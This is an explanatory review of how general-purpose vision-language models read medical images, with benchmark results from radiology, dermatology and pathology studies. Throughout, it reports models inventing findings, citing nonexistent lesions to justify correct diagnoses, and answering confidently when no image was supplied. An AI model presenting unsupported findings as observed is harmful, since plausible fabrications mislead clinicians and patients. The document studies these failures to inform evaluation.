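# Hallucination and faulty diagnostic reasoning in general-purpose AI models that read medical images

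## How general-purpose models read medical images and how clinicians reach a diagnosis

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts both images and text. GPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google and Claude from Anthropic are general-purpose vision-language models, which their developers built for all subjects. Medical vision-language models, such as Google's MedGemma, have had further training on medical data. Patients and clinicians now upload X-rays, scans, microscope slides and photographs of skin to the general-purpose models and ask what the images show.

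A model may describe a finding that the image does not contain, which researchers call hallucination. It may also reach a diagnosis, sometimes the correct one, by steps that no competent clinician would accept. A simple count of wrong answers does not capture these problems. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for software developers, the company did not design Claude to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CT or MRI. OpenAI warns against using its models for medical advice and says they are unsuitable for specialised images such as CT scans.

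### From pixels to words

Software first cuts the image into small square patches, which measure 28 pixels a side in Claude and 32 in GPT-6 Astra. In Claude, each patch becomes one token, the unit a language model takes in and produces (in text, a word or part of one). An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels therefore becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Google instead sets a token budget for each image. Its *Media resolution* gives the default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 as about 1,120 tokens.

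The steps below use the open Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba as an example because their developers have published the design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a "merger" and a language model. The encoder is a neural network that turns each image patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like in its surroundings. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the encoder is first trained to match pictures to their captions. This training rewards the encoder for preserving what captions mention, and everyday captions seldom mention details such as a faint line at the edge of a lung.

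The merger then compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one and converts it to the kind of vector the language model uses for words. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), Qwen3-VL turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 784 tokens, each representing a 32 by 32 pixel square. These tokens go into the language model's context alongside the question, and the model generates its answer one token at a time.

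The model computes each new token from everything in its context: the image vectors, the question and the words it has already written. But it can write "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) without relying on the image vectors. If the question mentions a breathless patient with swollen ankles, those words alone make the model likely to mention an effusion. Researchers call this text-based expectation the language prior, and use the term "grounding" for an answer's dependence on the content of the supplied image. Once the model has written that an effusion is present, the diagnosis that follows also depends on that statement. Errors can therefore begin at different points. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces them to misrecognition of the image, faulty recall of medical knowledge or a failure to combine the two.

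### Losses on the way in

Large images are usually scaled down before they reach the encoder. Claude 4.7 and later models take at most 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 patches. GPT-6 Astra keeps images at full size by default but rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches, and its "high" setting scales images down to 2,500 patches. Claude's limits would reduce a chest X-ray of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels to about 1,930 pixels a side. If the X-ray covers a field 43 centimetres wide, a nodule (a small round spot in the lung) 15 millimetres wide goes from about 105 pixels to 67, a little over two patches across, and remains easy to make out. A line two pixels wide, which the edge of a partly collapsed lung might produce, shrinks to little more than one pixel.

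Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured this loss of detail with random five-character codes printed on plain images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half the codes when the capitals were 4.2 pixels tall on an image 1,024 pixels wide, but needed 12 pixels on one 8,000 pixels wide. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the required height rose from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small details in large photographs. Sending each photograph as an overview plus up to nine tiles cut from the original raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. When the detail had disappeared, both families answered about half the time that they could not tell. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, and Claude did so in 5% to 9%. None of the photographs were medical, so the percentages cannot be applied to radiology,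 but the resizing rules apply to any upload.

The evidence for biomedical images comes from small, older models. *The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL on radiology, pathology and microscopy. Without extra training, the model scored about the same on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, with reduced images (39.3%) as with full-size ones (39.7%). After training on full-size images, it scored 42.5% at full size and 38.5% on reduced images. On a cell-microscopy task, the same reduction cut accuracy from 97.2% to 48.5%. Part of that drop probably reflects unfamiliarity with the image size rather than lost detail, since models trained on reduced images also did worse when given full-size ones.

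Converting a scan to an ordinary picture also loses grey-scale depth, though this is less obvious. Hospitals store scans in DICOM, a file format that, according to *ABRA* (2026), holds 12 to 16 bits per pixel, or 4,096 to 65,536 levels. An ordinary picture has 256 levels per colour channel. CT values convert to Hounsfield units, a density scale on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0. Radiologists view one range of this scale, called a "window", at a time and switch between windows for lung, soft tissue and bone. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to pack three windows into one colour picture, with red covering −1,024 to 1,024, green −135 to 215 and blue 0 to 80. The range from 0 to 80, which is used to tell brain tissue from fresh bleeding, gets only ten levels in the red channel, where each level covers 8 units, but all 256 in the blue channel.

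The standard image inputs of Claude and the OpenAI models accept formats such as JPEG and PNG, not DICOM, so whoever exports the image fixes the window (the range of scan values shown as shades of grey) before the model receives it. Conversion can also introduce errors without warning. *MIRROR* (2026) points out that some X-ray files store brightness in reverse, and software that ignores the flag marking this turns them into photographic negatives. Neither Claude nor the OpenAI models process a file's metadata, so the patient's age, the scale in millimetres and the position of a slice reach the model only if someone types them in or they appear in the image itself.

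CT and MRI scans lose the most information when general-purpose models read them. One examination can comprise hundreds or even thousands of images, according to *The Art of Medicine*, and a radiologist scrolls through them. MedGemma 1.5's encoder handles only two-dimensional colour images, so its developers supply at most 85 slices, evenly spaced when the stack has more. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) used at most 48 slices, taken every 5 millimetres from the middle 80% of the volume, each no more than 512 pixels on its longer side. The researchers sent each slice to the model as a separate request and pooled the answers. A model that receives slices one by one cannot follow a round spot up and down the stack, which is how a radiologist distinguishes a nodule from a blood vessel in cross-section. A message on claude.ai can hold 20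 images, so a patient who uploads a scan there has to choose the slices, and that choice limits which findings the model can report.

### How a radiologist reaches a diagnosis

Suppose a 61-year-old smoker has had a cough for six weeks. A chest X-ray shows a 15-millimetre nodule with an irregular edge in the upper right lung. Everything else is normal.

Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, divide the radiologist's work into detection (noticing that something merits a closer look), recognition (deciding that it is disease), discrimination (identifying the type of lesion) and diagnosis. The later steps all depend on detection, which depends on search. Teachers commonly train beginners to search an image in a fixed order, but in the studies Waite and colleagues review, students trained this way covered more of the image without interpreting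 it any better. Experts search more freely, reach abnormalities sooner and spend less time on irrelevant structures.

After finding the nodule, the radiologist describes its size, position, edge and density, and compares it with any earlier film. A colleague can check this description against the image. The radiologist then lists the diseases that could explain the nodule, known as the differential diagnosis. Here the list includes lung cancer, tuberculosis, a scar from an old infection and a benign growth. The patient's history changes the order of the list. Older age and smoking make cancer more likely, while an identical nodule on a film from ten years ago would make it much less likely.

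*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) stresses that most interpretation depends heavily on clinical circumstances, past history and previous imaging. The measured benefit can still be modest. In a 1997 study it cites, five experienced radiologists reached 77% accuracy on plain X-rays without clinical information and 80% with it. The history changes how much weight a radiologist gives a finding. In a vision-language model, it can also make the finding more likely to appear in the answer, whether or not the image shows it.

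The process ends with a decision, in this case to do a CT scan, and some statement of how sure the radiologist is. Brady describes a report as an opinion based on weighing evidence, and warns against expecting it to be definitive.

Radiologists make errors at every stage. Brady puts their error rate at 3–5% in daily practice and around 30% in retrospective studies, and attributes 60–80% of errors to failures to notice an abnormality. Eye tracking can show at what stage some of these failures occur. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early experiment by Kundel and Nodine in which radiologists never looked at about 30% of the lung nodules they missed. Their gaze rested near another 25% for less than 600 milliseconds, and they looked at the remaining 45% for longer but still did not report them. Radiologists also perceive disease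 where none exists, a problem that *Visual Illusions in Radiology* examines.

Clinicians, like models, both miss findings and report ones that aren't there. But a radiologist can move closer, change the window or go back to the previous film, while a model in its basic form works from one fixed set of tokens. Software can narrow that gap. Vohra and Xu had models name the region they needed, then gave them that region cropped from the original photograph. On Gemini, this matched or beat the tiles with about 40% of the image tokens.

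Clinicians in other specialties work in a similar order with different material. A dermatologist can touch a lesion and compare it with the rest of the patient's skin, but a single photograph leaves out most of that skin. A pathologist switches between low magnification to see the tissue's architecture and high magnification to see individual cells, and can order further stains. MedGemma 1.5, by contrast, receives at most 126 patches of a slide, all at one magnification, and software picks them at random if the slide yields more. An ophthalmologist reads photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina together with eye pressure, visual acuity and a direct examination.

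### Hallucination, omission, mislocation and misinterpretation

A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support, presented as if observed. On the smoker's X-ray, a model hallucinates if it reports fluid around the left lung, because that lung is normal. An extreme case, called a mirage, is a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. An omission is the failure to report a visible finding, for example when the model describes the heart, ribs and diaphragm correctly but never mentions the nodule. In a mislocation, the model reports the nodule but places it in the left lung instead of the right. X-rays are displayed with the patient's right side on the viewer's left, which makes this mistake more likely. In a misinterpretation, the model describes the nodule's size, location and irregular edge correctly but wrongly concludes that it is a harmless scar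 that needs no follow-up.

These terms overlap in practice. If a nodule is in the right lung, reporting "a nodule in the left lung" is, strictly, a statement that the image does not support, and *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists errors of side among hallucinations. An omission also becomes a false statement if the model adds that the lungs are clear. The distinction is still useful because a clinician can check a reported effusion by looking where it should be, but a finding left out of the report gives the clinician nothing to check.

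A model can also miss nearly every case of a single disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 432 X-rays that showed a pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected none of them, and the 72-billion-parameter version detected 19. MedGemma detected the pneumothorax in 35% of the same images, so image shrinking and grey-scale loss cannot fully explain the misses.

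### Narrow and wide definitions of hallucination

Zou and colleagues define hallucination narrowly, to cover only explicit statements that can be checked against the image. Their definition excludes omitted findings and anything that cannot be verified from the image alone. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines it more broadly, as any output that is factually wrong, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, provided the flaw could change a clinical decision. The broader definition includes a wrong drug dose in an answer to a text-only question.

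The choice greatly changes the measured hallucination rate. Imagine four reports on the smoker's X-ray, each containing ten statements and a different one of the errors above. Zou and colleagues count hallucinations by phrase. They would count the fluid and the wrong side, but not the failure to mention the nodule, nor the harmless scar if the X-ray alone cannot rule it out. The rate would then be 2 phrases in 40, or 5%. Kim and colleagues report the share of whole responses that are free of hallucination. By that measure, the reports with the fluid, the wrong side and the scar all contain hallucinations, and the one that omits the nodule arguably does too, so the rate for the same four reports is at least 3 in 4, or 75%.

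Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks of medical reasoning and information retrieval. The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for medical ones. The remaining 23.4% for general-purpose models is not comparable to a rate of invented findings on X-rays. Physicians who audited the hallucinations that persisted attributed 64–72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, most of which the narrow definition of hallucination would exclude.

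Reviews can blur the difference further. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, count omissions as hallucinations and give a hallucination rate of 8–15% for medical imaging. They acknowledge that the studies behind this range measured hallucination in different ways, so the range does not reflect a single definition.

### Right and wrong answers, sound and unsound reasoning

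Clinically misaligned reasoning is diagnostic reasoning whose steps depart from those a competent clinician would take or accept, whether or not the final answer is right. The term describes the reasoning but does not establish what goes wrong inside the models. There is no agreed threshold for applying it, and competent clinicians often differ in their judgments. A model's written explanation may also fail to reflect what determined its answer.

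An answer can be right or wrong whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad, which gives four combinations. In the table, a biopsy has shown that the smoker's nodule is cancer in every row except the third, where it has shown tuberculosis.

| Answer | Reasoning | What the model writes about the smoker's X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Irregular nodule in the upper right lung of a smoker; cancer is the leading candidate, CT advised |
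| Right | Unsound | Probable cancer, on the strength of a large mass in the left lung that does not exist |
| Wrong | Sound | The same text as in the first row, but the nodule turns out to be tuberculosis |
| Wrong | Unsound | Fluid around the left lung, therefore heart failure |

Scoring only for accuracy gives full marks to the right answer with the invented mass. *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticises existing evaluations on these grounds, because they can miss errors such as attributing a finding to the wrong anatomy. A model that reached "cancer" from the word "smoker" will fail on the next smoker whose lungs are normal. The same scoring gives no marks to the tuberculosis report, although a good radiologist might well have written it. Brady points out that later information can prove a person's conclusion false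 without showing that their judgement was at fault.

How often a model's answers and reasoning appear to differ in quality depends on how researchers test them. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored 3,033 responses to hospital cases from ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Scores for diagnosis and clinical reasoning rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This correlation does not justify ruling out superficial pattern-matching, as the study does, because the models wrote the reasoning to justify their diagnoses, and it scored well when it closely matched an expert panel's reasoning. A model that has the right diagnosis can often produce a matching justification, however it reached that diagnosis.

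## Diagnostic accuracy compared with clinicians

Published accuracy figures for general-purpose models reading medical images range from 1% to 88%, both from the second half of 2025. The models differ in ability, but the tests also differ in how hard the cases are, how much text comes with the image, and whether the model must name a diagnosis or pick one from a list.

### Radiology's Last Exam

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately difficult test from 50 single images. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions contributed cases, and two board-certified radiologists chose 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. They accepted a case only if both had seen it in the past five years and the image alone pointed to a single diagnosis. The researchers keep the images private so that developers cannot train models on them.

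In August 2025, five models each received the images three times through their public websites, with reasoning modes switched on. They were prompted to give only the single most specific diagnosis. Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees read the same images. Experts who did not know whose answers they were marking gave one point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct answer.

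The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, OpenAI's o3 23%, xAI's Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 cases. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 is 20% to 42%.

The trainees' overall accuracy of 45% is inconsistent with the accuracy Datta and colleagues report for each type of image. Averaging those results, weighted by the number of cases, should reproduce the overall score.

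| Readers | CT (24 cases) | MRI (13) | X-ray (13) | Weighted average | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79% | 98% | 89% | 86.5% | 83% |
| Trainees | 57% | 58% | 53% | 56.2% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 45% | 31% | 30.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 35% | 22% | 28.7% | 29% |

The trainees' reported overall score of 45% is inconsistent with their scores by image type, which were all at least 53%. The weighted average of those scores is (24 × 57 + 13 × 58 + 13 × 53) ÷ 50, or about 56%, and their results by body system average about 55%. The radiologists' results by body system average 84%, close to the reported 83%, and the two models' figures agree to within rounding. The paper also gives two different counts of its paediatric cases, ten and six, so at least some of its tables contain errors. It does not give enough information to tell whether the 45% or the more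 detailed figures are wrong.

This does not change the ranking for the models of August 2025, since the trainees were well ahead either way, but it matters for the next result. In November 2025 members of the same group ran Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 cases with the same prompt, and published the scores in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% in one run through Google's web interface. Through the API, which software uses to call a model, it averaged 57% over three runs on a high-thinking setting (29.5, 26 and 30 points out of 50).

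The claim in the title compares Gemini 3 Pro's 51% with 45% for the trainees. If the trainees actually scored 56%, the model was five percentage points behind them on the web and about level with them through the API (28.5 points against 28.1). The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* nevertheless repeats the claim while covering RadLE 2.0, a larger successor on which Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists in raw accuracy.

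Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points higher than GPT-5 had three months earlier on the same cases, an improvement that does not depend on the comparison with trainees. In one case, GPT-5 had mistaken acute appendicitis for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed it correctly, locating the swollen appendix and describing the inflamed fat around it.

### What clinical history adds

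RadLE withheld the patient's history, which radiologists normally have. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without it. The study used 180 examinations from a German university hospital, 60 each of X-ray, CT and MRI, and two radiologists picked the one image from each that showed the disease most clearly. Between December 2024 and March 2025, seven models read every image twice, first with a prompt that asked only for the most likely diagnosis, then with one that added the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

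The models gave the correct diagnosis in 17.3% of 2,520 readings. Gemini 2.0 did best at 29.2%, followed by GPT-4o at 23.3% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 19.4%. Adding the patient's history raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6% (134 of 1,260 readings) to 24.0% (302 of 1,260), although it also turned some right answers into wrong ones. Several models correctly diagnosed a twisted bowel on a CT image only after they had the history.

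Radiologists gained only slightly from the patient's history in the 1997 study that Brady cites. The models' accuracy more than doubled with it, which suggests that they got something from the text that radiologists did not. The clearest example is LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, which diagnosed 4 of the 180 images correctly without history and 34 with it. Because it could diagnose so little from the images alone, most of the extra correct diagnoses probably came from the text. The researchers read the answers and found that all seven models often gave the symptoms more weight than the image, and that many answers cited no specific finding from the image.

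In the same study, two radiologists checked each answer for hallucinations, defined as findings absent from the image or mistakes about the type of scan or part of the body. They found at least one in 74.4% of answers. The rate was lowest for Gemini 2.0 (51.7%) and highest for the search service Perplexity AI (82.8%). Invented findings accounted for nearly all of the total. For example, GPT-4o reported a compression fracture in a normal CT of the spine.

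When the prompt included the patient's history, the rate fell from 81.4% to 67.4%. (The paper gives the first figure as 83.5% in one place, but its count of 1,026 in 1,260 works out to 81.4%.) The fall is hard to interpret because the longer prompt also identified the image as an X-ray, a CT or an MRI, which would by itself prevent some misidentifications, and asked which finding had led to the diagnosis. A model that starts from the right disease will also tend to describe findings that happen to be in the image.

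Invented findings usually fitted the diagnosis. The radiologists judged 172 of Gemini 2.0's 180 descriptions plausible for the diagnosis given, whether or not the findings were in the image. A clinician who reads only the text would therefore have little reason to doubt the description.

### Key images and whole scans

von der Stück and colleagues never gave the models the history without the image, so their results cannot show how much each contributed. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, did. Their benchmark, RadM-Bench, combines 360 teaching cases from the public European collection Eurorad with 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published the study in August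 2026, by which time all of these models were at least a year old.

Each model listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists graded each diagnosis from 0 to 3 for completeness, and the researchers multiplied the grade by a weight that fell from 1.0 for first place to 0.2 for fifth. The highest result was the model's score for the case, so a complete diagnosis in second place earned 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Every model averaged below 1.5 on both sets of cases.

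Adding radiologist-selected images improved every model's score. On the teaching cases, o3 scored 0.48 with the history alone and 1.14 when the images were added to the history. On the hospital cases it scored 0.59 and 0.79, so it reached three quarters of its final score from the history alone. The hospital histories were about twice as long as the teaching ones, which may partly explain why o3 scored higher on them without images. For six of the larger models, the images improved the score on 20.0% to 27.8% of hospital cases and lowered it on 4.4% to 12.2%.

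For the hospital cases, Wu and colleagues also gave the models the full CT or MRI series, as video clips or as a sequence of frames. A typical case had 163 frames, compared with two selected images. All eight models that could process every frame did worse than with the selected images, by 5.3% to 31.4%, whereas a radiologist would expect to do better with the whole series. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.79 to 0.54, the same as its score with no images. When the researchers supplied only one frame in five, eight of the ten models still did worse than with the selected images.

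GPT-4o's mean score fell only from 0.77 to 0.69 when it received every frame, but its score changed on about two thirds of the 360 cases, rising on 110 and falling on 129. The change in the mean understates how much the quality of its answers depended on how the same scan was presented.

The most likely explanation is that the radiologist who picked the key images had already found the abnormalities. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that the models struggle to find the informative slices in a long sequence. The format may also have contributed, since video compression discards detail and the clips had lost grey-scale depth. Models that can scroll through the original scan and change the window might do better. But most published accuracy figures for CT and MRI, including those from RadLE and the German hospital, come from images that an expert selected, and patients who upload their own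 scans do not have that help.

### Exam-style results

Models matched radiologists earlier on quizzes and board examinations. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) presents "Case of the Day" questions at its annual meeting. Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reports a comparison by Benjamin Hou and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health, published in August 2025. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 56 of 95 questions from the 2024 meeting (59%), while two senior radiologists correctly answered 55 (58%) and 63 (66%).

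The most informative results come from the Japan Diagnostic Radiology Board Examination, which doctors can take after at least five years of radiology training. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 233 questions from three years of the exam, once with the images and once without. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) added the 2025 exam, bringing the total to 327 questions, and tested models released in November 2025. Three of the models from these studies were also tested on RadLE. In the table, the exam scores for o3 are from the 233-question set, and those for the Gemini models are from the 327-question set.

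| Model | Japanese exam, text only | Japanese exam, with images | RadLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67% | 72% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.5% | 70.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 85.3% | 51% (web), 57% (API) |

Much of the gap between the last two columns comes from the text of the exam questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 243 of the 327 questions correctly without the images, and a net 36 more with them. GPT-5.1's score rose from 71.6% to 74.6% with the images, a difference that could be due to chance. RadLE offers no such text, so a model has only the image to work from.

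Every question on the Japanese exam also lists five possible answers. Blind guessing adds little to high scores. If Gemini 3 Pro had worked out some answers and guessed the rest with a one-in-five chance of being right, a score of 85.3% would mean that it had worked out about 82%. The list helps more by ruling out all other answers. One question from 2024 describes a man in his 30s with a temporary speech disturbance and offers five types of brain tumour. A model that can identify the lesion only as a tumour has five candidates left, and the patient's age makes some of them less likely. On RadLE, the same model would have to name the tumour without a list.

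Some exams include questions without images, which raises a model's overall score. *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced Performance* tested two models on an in-training exam for US radiology residents. GPT-4o scored 69.8% overall, but its score was 88.1% on the 42 text-only questions and 57.8% on the 64 with images.

Familiarity with the cases may also raise the models' scores. In RadM-Bench, o3 scored 1.14 on the public teaching cases with images and 0.79 on the hospital cases, and the other three commercial models also did worse on the hospital cases. The teaching cases have been online for years, so they may have been in the models' training data, although Wu and colleagues did not test for this. The hospital histories were in Chinese, but this does not seem to explain the lower scores. Translating the histories into English lowered every model's score, although the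 translation software may have lost some information.

Teaching collections also favour textbook examples of unusual diseases. Rare diseases made up 45.6% of the teaching cases and 8.6% of the hospital cases. With images, all ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching set, the opposite of what a clinician would expect. Reasoning models also had a smaller advantage on the routine hospital cases. With images, o3 beat GPT-4o by 0.33 points on the teaching cases and by 0.02 on the hospital cases. Two large open models from China, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B, did better on the hospital cases than on the teaching cases, so the choice of cases can reverse a ranking.

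The recent exam results are still informative. Miki and colleagues also gave each model images from the wrong question. On 94 questions from the 2025 exam, Gemini 3 Pro got 83 right with the correct images, 72 with none and 65 with the wrong ones. It must therefore have extracted relevant information from the images on at least some questions. In the earlier study, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo scored 42% with images and 44% without.

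Gemini 3 Pro answered 83 questions correctly (88%). Five radiologists who had recently passed the same exam scored between 65% and 83%. The comparison is approximate because the radiologists reconstructed their answers three months later, from memory or notes, and worked out again any they could not recall. Still, it gives no reason to doubt that Gemini 3 Pro could pass.

### Skin and tissue

Dermatology has some of the largest tests on ordinary patients. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) used 5,811 hospital consultations with 46,405 photographs, and counted a model as correct if the dermatologist's diagnosis was among its first three suggestions. GPT-4.1 was correct in 42.25% of cases on public image collections but only 24.65% of the hospital cases, rising to 38.93% when it also had the referring clinician's notes. The best of four open models rose from 13.35%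 to 28.75% with the notes. As in radiology, models do worse on routine patients than on public cases, and adding text closes much of the gap.

Giving a model more text about the patient does not always help. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on photographs that patients had taken themselves. On every measure, adding the patient's age, the site on the body, the symptoms and their duration improved one model and made another worse, effects that an average across models would hide.

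The most recent models have also had difficulty diagnosing skin lesions. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 biopsy-confirmed lesions. For each lesion, the models received an ordinary close-up and a picture taken through a dermatoscope, an illuminated magnifying lens, and chose from six diagnoses or answered "unsure". GPT-6 Astra got 84 right and Claude Fable 5.1 got 85, both about 42%. Lynch, a dermatologist, had also taken a small image-recognition network that Google published in 2015 and trained it further on 68,011 skin images. That network got 125 right (62%).

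Each general-purpose model overused one diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra called 75 lesions basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, when only 25 were. Fourteen of those 75 were melanomas, which are far more dangerous. Claude Fable 5.1 called 53 lesions actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of sun damage, when only 20 were. The three systems correctly identified 8, 11 and 13 of the 30 melanomas, too few cases to rank them. The older network had an advantage because its training images came from the same archive as the test images, although Lynch had removed the test lesions and all other pictures of the same patients. The general-purpose models did not extract all the diagnostic information in these images, since a far smaller system extracted more.

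Lynch's comparison had no human readers, but *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports a study that compared specialised systems with clinicians. Clinicians with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy chose the right diagnosis in 74.2% of cases, compared with 72.2% for PanDerm, a model for skin images, and 56.7% for an older network. The two studies used different lesions, so subtracting Lynch's 42% from the experts' 74% would not give a valid measure of the gap.

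In pathology, *CaseScope* (2026) measured how often models named the exact diagnosis from material on a whole case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 60.6% of teaching cases and 37.8% of atlas cases. GPT-5.6-sol scored 39.9% and 25.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from early 2025, scored 5.0% and 6.8%. The newer commercial models were much more accurate than the small one, but their accuracy depended heavily on the source of the cases. Neither *CaseScope* nor Lynch tested a Gemini 4 model.

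### Limits of accuracy comparisons

A model's overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test. Half of the lesions in Lynch's sample were harmless, and GPT-6 Astra was right on 29% of those and Claude Fable 5.1 on 39%. On the other half they scored 55% and 46%, so the two tied overall. If a clinic saw nine harmless lesions for every one that needed attention, and the same rates held, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy would be about 32% and Claude Fable 5.1's about 40%. Accuracy in a real clinic would differ again, because even the harmless lesions in this sample had been worrying enough to biopsy. Radiology has a similar problem. Miki and colleagues point out that radiologists in practice have to find the important abnormality among many normal images, which board examinations do not test.

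Leaving out the history and earlier scans makes a test cleaner but less like medical practice, for both human readers and models. Including more context, however, can give models a radiologist's findings to rely on. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, models and the doctors on the ward had similar scores on the 195 cases for which every model returned a diagnosis. But the models had radiology reports as well as the scans, and most of them scored significantly lower when those reports were less detailed, so their performance depended partly on what a radiologist had already written.

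These comparisons usually include very few clinicians, so whether a model "matches radiologists" can depend on which ones took part. RadLE included four radiologists and four trainees, the RSNA comparison included two radiologists, and the Japanese comparison included five. On the RSNA questions, o1 answered one more correctly than one radiologist and seven fewer than the other. On the 2025 Japanese exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74%, slightly above the new radiologists' average of 72% but well below the best of them, who scored 83%.

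RadLE's scores also don't show whether a correct diagnosis came from sound reasoning or luck, because its prompt did not allow explanations. On the Japanese exam the models did explain their answers, and on one question some models chose the right diagnosis but gave incomplete or inaccurate explanations. The question concerned a pregnant woman with a cyst on her left ovary. A solid nodule in the cyst wall looked like cancer but was a harmless effect of pregnancy. Two of the five new radiologists chose the wrong diagnosis, while all four models chose the right one. Gemini 3 Pro described the nodule and gave reasons for thinking it benign, including its smooth edge and the pregnancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted the nodule without assessing its appearance. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 never mentioned it, and GPT-5.1 also placed the cyst on the wrong side of the body.

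## Tests that take the image away

In the simplest test of grounding, researchers ask a model a question about an image but leave the image out. A well-grounded model should point out that the image is missing. Gemini 3 Pro answered about three quarters of the Japanese exam questions correctly in this test.

Researchers can count how often a model's responses to open questions mention that the image is missing, or how often the model still picks the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy without the image depends on the questions as much as on the model, because a detailed history or the answer options can reveal the correct answer. It also cannot show whether the model would have used an image if given one.

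### Journal quizzes without their pictures

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, the picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the clinical challenges from *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. Clinicians who rated both sets found that the NEJM cases require close study of the image, while most JAMA cases can be solved from the text.

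The researchers tested the models on 743 NEJM and 1,141 JAMA questions, with and without the images. They then repeated the test on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many of these consist only of "What is the diagnosis?" and a list of five diseases, so random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | JAMA, with / without images | NEJM, with / without images | 175 image-dependent questions, with / without images |
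|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% / 82.9% | 80.9% / 67.6% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% / 74.9% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% / 82.7% | 80.9% / 67.0% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% / 78.4% | 75.9% / 66.5% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% / 68.9% | 66.9% / 37.3% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

Without images, GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly, where guessing would yield about 35. A model that could answer 22% of the questions without images and guessed on the rest would get about the same score. Adding the images raised GPT-5's score by 29 points.

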